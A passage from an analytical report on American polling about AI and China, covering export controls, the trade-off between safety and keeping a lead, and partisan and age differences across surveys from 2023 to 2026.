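| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 22% | 43% | 77% |

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, competing with other countries ranked well below keeping AI under human control. It also ranked below protecting American workers, which about eight in ten adults considered extremely or very important, according to Labow. Respondents rated every goal on the same scale, so differences in scale cannot explain these gaps.

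Keeping the American lead ranks higher among foreign-policy goals. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults from a probability panel. Fifty-eight percent called keeping the American technological edge a very important goal in relations with China, compared with 62 percent for avoiding a military conflict and 43 percent for working with China on common concerns. Americans seem to want an edge over China, but they rank it behind safety and jobs when asked about AI itself.

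Older people care much more about keeping the American lead. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Pew found this gap in a probability panel, so careless answers are less likely to be the only reason Gen Z barely reacted to the warning about China in the America's New Majority Project poll.

In RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many people want the US to lead because of the technology's benefits, while fear of a Chinese lead reflects their view of China in general. The data are only correlations, but if RAND is right, people who mainly want the benefits might be more willing to accept a tie with China than people who distrust the Chinese government.

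RAND also notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores. Concern about China leading in AI evidently did not stop many Americans from trying a Chinese product, although the people who downloaded it may not be the ones who are concerned.

### Who Americans think is ahead

In June 2026 President Trump said, "We are leading China by a lot", but in Pew Research Center's survey that month only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent thought China was, 18 percent considered the two about equal and 33 percent were not sure. At least 31 percent of adults therefore considered leadership extremely or very important but did not believe that their country had it.

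Sixteen percent of people who use AI chatbots said the United States was ahead, compared with 9 percent of those who don't. But 36 percent of each group said China was ahead, so using chatbots, most of which are American, does not seem to dispel the impression that China leads.

Another poll from about the same time, by the research firm Public First, had a very different result. Just over half of Americans saw their own country as the dominant AI power, according to the Politico article *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). For Pew to get that result by requiring everyone to name one of the two countries, about three-quarters of those who answered "equal" or "not sure" would have had to choose the United States. That is possible, but the wording probably contributed. People may call a country dominant because its companies are large, while believing that its rival's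 technology is more advanced.

These beliefs affect what a question about "keeping" the lead measures. A voter who thinks China is ahead may interpret a proposal to protect the American lead as one to catch up, or may ignore the premise and favor whatever helps the United States.

### Restrictions on chips, cloud services and models

Developing powerful AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips, and American companies design the most advanced of these chips. The US government can therefore try to slow China with export controls, which bar companies from selling certain products to certain countries. A Chinese company can get around a chip ban by renting computing power from an American cloud provider, so some policymakers want to restrict that as well. Others would ban exports of the models themselves. All of these policies aim to slow China's AI development without limiting America's.

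In September 2023, 73 percent of voters wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing and 9 percent did not, according to the AI Policy Institute. The institute asked again in its *AIPI Survey* dated May 3, apparently in 2024, this time giving arguments from both sides. The argument against was that a restriction would speed up China's own chip industry and damage business relations. In that survey, 61 percent supported the restriction, 10 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know. Support was 12 points lower than in 2023, but opposition was almost the same. The arguments may have made some people unsure without turning them against the policy, though the surveys also drew on different panels.

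Opinion on exporting models has been steadier. The May survey found 64 percent in favor of making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries. TIME reported 63 percent for the institute's June 2024 poll, and AIPI found 63 percent again in January 2025. Opposition stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Respondents to the May and January surveys had read that a ban could hurt innovation and small companies and would be hard to enforce.

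The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports a June 18, 2026 survey of 1,023 likely voters about three bills in Congress. Sixty-six percent supported more congressional oversight of advanced AI chip exports, 63 percent supported making companies in allied countries follow American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and 60 percent supported requiring exporters to check whether chips were going to banned buyers. Opposition to each was between 13 and 15 percent. The questions described what the bills would do and gave no arguments against them.

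Two pollsters found less support. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports that 40 percent approved of restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI, 17 percent disapproved and 44 percent did neither. In YouGov's *Policy Support*, a May 2025 survey, 30 percent supported ending limits on where American AI chips can be sold, 37 percent were opposed and 34 percent were not sure.

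| Poll | Restriction | For | Against | No side | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Chinese access to American cloud computing | 73% | 9% | 18% | 89% |
| AI Policy Institute, apparently May 2024 | The same, with arguments on both sides | 61% | 10% | 30% | 86% |
| AIPI, January 2025 | Ban on exporting powerful models to adversaries | 63% | 15% | 23% | 81% |
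| Verasight, April 2025 | Chinese access to critical technologies | 40% | 17% | 44% | 70% |
| YouGov, May 2025 | Keeping limits on where AI chips can be sold | 37% | 30% | 34% | 55% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and others | 64% | 16% | 19% | 80% |

Verasight's figure is lower largely because its question offered a middle answer. Among people who took a side, 70 percent approved. YouGov's result is harder to explain that way. Its question was about sales "around the world" and did not name China, so respondents may have thought more about limiting American business than about limiting a rival. If so, the restrictions are popular partly because they target China.

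The AI Policy Institute and American Compass both favor a tough line on this subject, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which has less at stake, found similar support. In its surveys, 68 percent in 2025 and 69 percent in 2026 wanted to prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, according to *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*. But the word "sensitive" suggests that such sales are dangerous.

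American Compass tested whether people would settle for less than a full ban on selling AI chips to China. Respondents read an argument for allowing sales and one for banning them, then chose between the two. They were then offered a compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58 percent supported a ban on all sales, 33 percent would sell only the older chips and 9 percent would sell the most advanced ones. A majority therefore backed the full ban even when a milder option was available, whereas a ban on building more powerful AI lost most of its supporters when voters could choose safety standards instead. People may find it easier to support a strict ban when another country bears most of the burden.

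### Doubts about whether the restrictions work

Many people who support slowing China doubt that export controls work. In Verasight's *Two-thirds of Americans say U.S. tech sanctions are ineffective or counterproductive* (2025), 35 percent said that export controls were effective in stopping the companies they target from developing technology with military uses. Another 35 percent said they were not effective, and 29 percent said they backfired by pushing those companies to develop their own technology. But "stopping" is a high standard, and someone who called the controls ineffective might still think it worthwhile to delay a Chinese company by two years.

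Change Research's 65 percent for preserving the American lead over China also seems to include voters who doubt the existing policies. According to the questionnaire in Change Research's *Methodology* (2025), voters read that the government had policies to slow China's AI development and chose among three views: that protecting the lead is vital and the policies should continue; that the goal makes sense, but the policies "aren't working and hurt U.S. companies"; or that the United States should not try to limit China's AI development at all. The 65 percent apparently combines the first two, so it measures support for the goal and overstates support for the policies.

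The questionnaire shows that the 62 percent who chose strict rules in the survey's trade-off question accepted that these might make American companies "less competitive globally". Change Research's own article on the survey left those words out. Swartz's description of the question was therefore accurate, though it looked exaggerated when compared with the article's shortened wording.

### Slowing China or speeding up America

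In January 2025, AIPI asked people which kind of policy they preferred for keeping a lead over China. Forty-five percent chose export controls and security requirements to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly. Twenty-five percent chose subsidies and less regulation to help America develop it quickly, and 30 percent were not sure.

The result suggests that people who want a lead do not necessarily want faster American development. But each answer combined two policies, so someone who liked subsidies but wanted to keep regulation had no suitable choice. Respondents also could not reject the goal of a lead, which may be one reason so many were unsure.

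In the AI Policy Institute's June 18, 2026 poll, 64 percent gave priority to restricting sales when national security requires it, and 25 percent to helping American companies sell more technology abroad. The first option was easy to accept because the phrase "when needed" left open how often a restriction would be needed.

In the institute's June 2024 poll, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI. Some of them may want a lead in order to make AI safer everywhere.

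### Two readings of the support for export controls

Voters may support export controls because they want both safety and a lead. If China has to slow down, the United States can test its models carefully without falling behind, which makes the trade-off politicians describe between safety and the lead less severe. Alternatively, voters may want to limit China but not the United States, in which case they would support export controls but resist an agreement that slowed both countries.

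Some evidence supports the first reading. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 10 and 11, 2026, 64 percent of voters supported export controls and 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, so at least 42 percent wanted both limits on China's access and rules for American companies. Answers to an American Compass poll also suggest that racing is not the main motive of people who would ban sales of at least the most advanced chips. About 37 percent of them found most convincing the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, while about 17 percent chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead.

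However, wanting domestic safety rules is also compatible with the second reading, because such rules require no agreement with China. Support for international cooperation is a more relevant comparison. In the same AI Policy Institute poll, controls on adversaries led by 48 points, while shared safety standards, which 55 percent supported, led by 29. But the warning that China would continue without restrictions appeared only in the argument against shared standards. Between 9 and 45 percent of voters supported the controls without supporting shared standards, a range too wide to favor either reading.

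Some Americans who want to restrict China also want to cooperate with it. In the American Compass survey, 39 percent of respondents saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Of this group, 55 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi for more economic cooperation, while 24 percent wanted him to separate the two economies further. Those who wanted a deal may simply have wanted cheaper goods, which would not mean they supported shared limits on AI.

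A May 2026 Morning Consult survey of 750 Republican voters, conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, came closer to asking about an AI agreement with China than the 2018 GovAI question on cooperation did. Respondents read that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" that would keep terrorists from using AI in attacks, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons and let America set the global standard. Seventy-seven percent supported negotiating such an agreement and 9 percent opposed it. The question named a president most Republicans like, listed only benefits and mentioned no American concession. The result shows that these voters do not object to negotiating with China as such, but support for an agreement on American terms fits the second reading as well as the first.

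The AI Policy Institute could narrow the range from its June poll without new polling by publishing how supporters of export controls answered the question on shared standards. If they were less likely than other voters to support the standards, that would favor the second reading, though general distrust of foreign governments could produce the same pattern.

A better test would make people choose between the two kinds of restraint. A pollster could offer either continued export controls with no limits on American AI, or an agreement in which the United States lifts the controls and inspectors enforce the same AI limits in both countries. If they trust the inspections, people who support controls mainly for safety should be willing to accept the agreement, while people who mainly want China to stay behind should still refuse it.

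An experiment could also vary how well export controls seem to work. A randomly chosen half of the sample would read that China had learned to make its own advanced chips, so the controls no longer slowed it down. Everyone would then choose among faster American development, an agreement limiting both countries, and safety rules for American companies alone. If the news moved people toward an agreement, they had probably supported controls as a way to get safety without losing the lead. If it moved them toward faster development, staying ahead of China probably mattered more to them than slowing AI.

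## How Republicans and Democrats differ when China is mentioned

On most questions about AI safety alone, Democrats and Republicans differ by no more than 12 points. They differ by 20 points or more on whether the United States should work with a wide group of countries and on how important it is to lead the world in AI. But mentioning China does not always divide them. In two 2024 polls, equal shares of Democratic and Republican voters preferred safety when the alternative was beating China or being first to build extremely powerful AI.

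### How large a party gap has to be

A party gap here is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, so it is negative when more Republicans give that answer. Its margin of error is larger than the margin for either party. In its September 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) reports margins of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. The margin for the gap between them is

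√(4.3² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.4 points.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in the June 2026 poll. Allowing for the poll's uneven weights, the margin of error for the gap between the parties is about 10 points when both parties are near 50 percent and about 8 points when both are near 80 percent.

Several pollsters do not report how many respondents belonged to each party. For those polls, the last column of the tables below assumes that each party made up about 35 percent of the sample and that the weights were as uneven as the AI Policy Institute's. Gallup's 9-point gap on safety rules would exceed its margin of error with as few as 240 respondents from each party.

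### Questions about safety alone

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Larger than its margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Limits on AI, over the fastest development | 64% | 66% | −2 | No |
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety and data security rules, over speed | 88% | 79% | +9 | Yes |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest, over innovation | 83% | 77% | +6 | No |
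| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards, over no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 | No |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety review, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 73% | 56% | +17 | Yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | +22 | Yes |
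| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety, over innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 | No |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 | Yes |

Most Republicans and most Democrats chose the cautious answer every time, so the parties differed only in the size of their majorities. In its report on the June poll, the AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest at 11 points, on export controls. But its own topline results show a 17-point gap on banning more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation. There were also gaps of 14 and 15 points on banning local data centers. The institute is right that the parties are close on mandatory standards, but Republicans are less willing than Democrats to accept a ban.

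Part of the 22-point gap in the Annenberg survey may come from loyalty to the president, since respondents were judging what the government had done under Trump. When Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether there should be more regulation to limit AI's negative effects, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said yes. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Even that gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey.

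The AI Policy Institute's questions on government review show a similar pattern. Republican support stayed between 62 and 66 percent on four of these questions. Democratic support was 56 percent for testing that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, and 64 percent for a review process that White House officials were considering. It rose to 74 and 76 percent when the institute asked people to choose between review and a more permissive approach. Asking people to choose between two policies, rather than support or oppose one, may have contributed to the rise, but it did not change Republican support. Some Democrats may have been reluctant to endorse something the Trump administration was doing.

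Loyalty is a less obvious explanation for the gap on whether AI is developing too fast, because AP-NORC did not ask respondents to judge the government. But some Republicans may have taken their view from Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown earlier that month. Labow reports that Republicans and Democrats are similarly concerned about keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

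### Questions about other countries

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Larger than its margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Develop AI with a broad group of allies | 58% | 30% | +28 | Yes |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate regulations with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Work with other countries on shared safety standards | 55% | 49% | +6 | No |
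| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | +2 | No |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | −20 | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Export controls on China, Russia and other adversaries | 61% | 72% | −11 | Yes |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Chinese leadership is a greater risk than rapid American development | 37% | 47% | −10 | Yes |
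| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | No trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement | 66% | 82% | −16 | Yes |

The best evidence that international questions divide the parties more than safety questions comes from the Gallup and Fox News polls. In Gallup's survey, the gap between the parties was 9 points on safety rules and 28 on working with a broad group of allies. In the May Fox News poll, it was 6 points on protecting the public interest and about 20 on coordinating regulations. Each pollster asked the same people both kinds of question, so differences between samples cannot explain the wider gaps, although differences in the questions could.

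The 28-point difference in Gallup's poll overstates Republican opposition to cooperation. Respondents could also choose to work with a smaller group of the closest allies, and Vigers and Lall report that only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work independently, compared with 14 percent of all adults. The parties disagreed mainly about how many allies to involve.

Pew's 20-point gap on American leadership is also a difference of degree, since 86 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats called leadership at least somewhat important. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think China was ahead (30 percent versus 43 percent), so that belief does not explain why they care more about the lead. Only 17 percent of Republicans thought the United States was ahead.

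### Why two surveys found little difference on agreements

The AI Policy Institute found that Republicans supported shared safety standards by 49 to 33 percent and Democrats by 55 to 28. Support differed by only 6 points between the parties, even though the question included opponents' argument that China would continue "without restrictions". Independents were the most favorable, at 60 to 16, but Balara reports that they split 50 to 50 on coordinating regulations in the Fox News poll.

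In a University of Maryland poll, Republicans and Democrats supported a treaty on autonomous weapons almost equally, although a new international agency would enforce it. Support also differed little between the most Republican states (71 percent) and the most Democratic ones (76 percent).

Both surveys gave respondents arguments from each side before asking them to decide, whereas the published Gallup and Fox News questions only listed the options. Without arguments to consider, people may rely more on their party's general attitude toward foreign governments. If they read a description of the danger, such as weapons that fire without human control, they can judge that too. The Maryland respondents also showed almost no party gap on domestic rules, with 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanting AI programs that make important decisions to pass a government test. So the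 survey format may have narrowed party differences on every subject.

Careless answers cannot explain much of the difference from the Fox News result, although they could shrink a gap and both surveys used opt-in panels. About 70 percent of respondents in each party would have to answer at random to reduce a true gap of 20 points to 6. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 81 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's performance, which would be impossible if that many had answered at random.

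### What changes when a question names China

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll included two consecutive questions on safety review. Neither named China, but one mentioned foreign competitors. The party gap was 12 points on both questions. Republican support was 62 percent with the mention of competitors and 64 percent without it, while Democratic support was 74 percent with it and 76 percent without.

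The institute did name China in July 2024, when it asked nearly 1,000 people what Trump should put first if he won a second term. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that 48 percent of Trump voters and the same share of Biden voters chose protecting Americans from AI's harms over keeping ahead of China. A month earlier, 75 percent of each party had preferred a careful approach over a race to build extremely powerful AI, though the careful option also promised to keep dangerous tools from foreign adversaries, which may have raised its support among Republicans.

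America's New Majority Project also found that Republicans and Democrats agreed on policy but disagreed about China. Nearly equal shares of the two parties wanted limits on AI before the pollsters mentioned China. The parties then differed by 10 points on whether Chinese leadership was the greater risk, and by 16 on whether the Chinese Communist Party could be trusted to keep an agreement. The project's summary does not break down support for limits by party after the warning about China, so it does not show whether the warning moved more Republicans than Democrats.

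Republicans were the least trusting party, but most still supported negotiating with China. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey of Republican voters, 47 percent strongly supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and another 30 percent somewhat supported it. If this survey and the 2024 poll both describe Republicans accurately, at least 59 percent support the negotiations but have no trust in China to comply. The survey question described Trump as able to force China to accept American rules, so some supporters may have assumed that China would comply whether or not it could be trusted.

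Republicans and Democrats seem to differ on AI safety rules that might put the country's lead at risk. In Change Research's April 2026 survey, which described stricter rules as potentially ceding the lead to China, Swartz found a "clear partisan difference". More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, but Swartz does not say that a majority did. In the firm's March 2025 survey, where the stated drawback was that American companies might become less competitive globally, a majority of each party favored strict rules. Mentioning China may have lowered Republican support, but a year of Trump's arguments against regulation may also have lowered it.

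In the December 2025 Fox News poll, majorities in both parties preferred careful development to rapid advancement that would keep a lead over China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid advancement, according to Balara. The article gives no percentages by party, so readers cannot tell whether this difference exceeded the poll's margin of error.

### Divisions among Trump's voters

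Treating Republicans as a single group hides a disagreement within Trump's coalition. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) separated Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who do not. Respondents chose whether AI should be safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or developed as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. MAGA voters split evenly, at 42 percent for each option, while 54 percent of Trump's other voters chose safety.

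This 12-point difference is as large as the party gap on many of the safety questions. A general dislike of regulation does not explain it, because only 13 percent of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were mostly unconvinced that no regulation was best. The two groups also differed on whether the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads in AI. Fifty-five percent of MAGA voters said it had, compared with 43 percent of other Trump voters and 26 percent of Harris voters.

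Politico covered the subject again in September. Goddard reports that many respondents, especially Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over China and other countries.

### Age and gender

Age divides Americans at least as much as party does on the importance of leading in AI. Pew found a 30-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults, compared with 20 points between the parties. Fifty percent of men called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 36 percent of women.

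Democrats were the more cautious party in both the December Fox News poll and the May poll, but which age group was more cautious depended on the alternative. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose careful development over a lead on China. In May, when the alternative was innovation, 66 percent of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and over. Younger voters may be fairly open to innovation but less interested in beating China, which would fit their answers to Pew.

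### Has the party gap widened since 2023?

The parties have probably moved apart on AI in general, but there is too little evidence to say whether they have done so on questions about China. None of these pollsters appears to have published results by party for the same question about China in two different years.

The most comparable questions set safety or limits against speed or innovation. On these, the partisan gap was −2 points in the America's New Majority Project poll of May 2024, zero in the AI Policy Institute's poll that June, 9 points in Gallup's 2025 survey and 7 in the September 2026 poll. These results are consistent with the gap widening after Trump returned to office and began to oppose regulation. But "limits" on development and "maintaining" safety rules are different policies, and the rise from zero to 7 points is small enough to be due to chance.

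There is no good comparison for a pause. Rethink Priorities found no party difference on a six-month pause in April 2023. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found a 17-point party gap on a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only an 8-point gap when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The gap on the same ban depends so much on the alternative that the 2023 result cannot serve as a baseline for either figure.

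In 2023, when asked a question that did not mention other countries, 46 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the share of Republicans was higher. By 2025, the share had risen to 51 percent among Democrats, according to Mahoning Matters, and fallen to about half among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties still differed on regulation, though both distrusted China as a regulator of AI.

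Republicans and Democrats have since diverged in their attitudes toward AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites the Axios Harris poll. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring some Republicans.

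Republicans' greater warmth toward AI has not reduced their demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people in late winter and summer 2026. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans and from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties went from 24 to 22 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

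Trump voters' views on the choice between safety and beating China do not seem to have changed much. Forty-eight percent chose safety in the July 2024 poll. In Politico's May 2026 poll, 42 percent of MAGA voters and 54 percent of other Trump voters did, which would average 48 percent if the two groups were equal in size. The two polls' questions were worded similarly but not identically, and Politico's article does not give the share of Harris voters who chose safety. If that share was well above the 48 percent of Biden voters in 2024, the gap between the parties widened because Democrats changed their minds.
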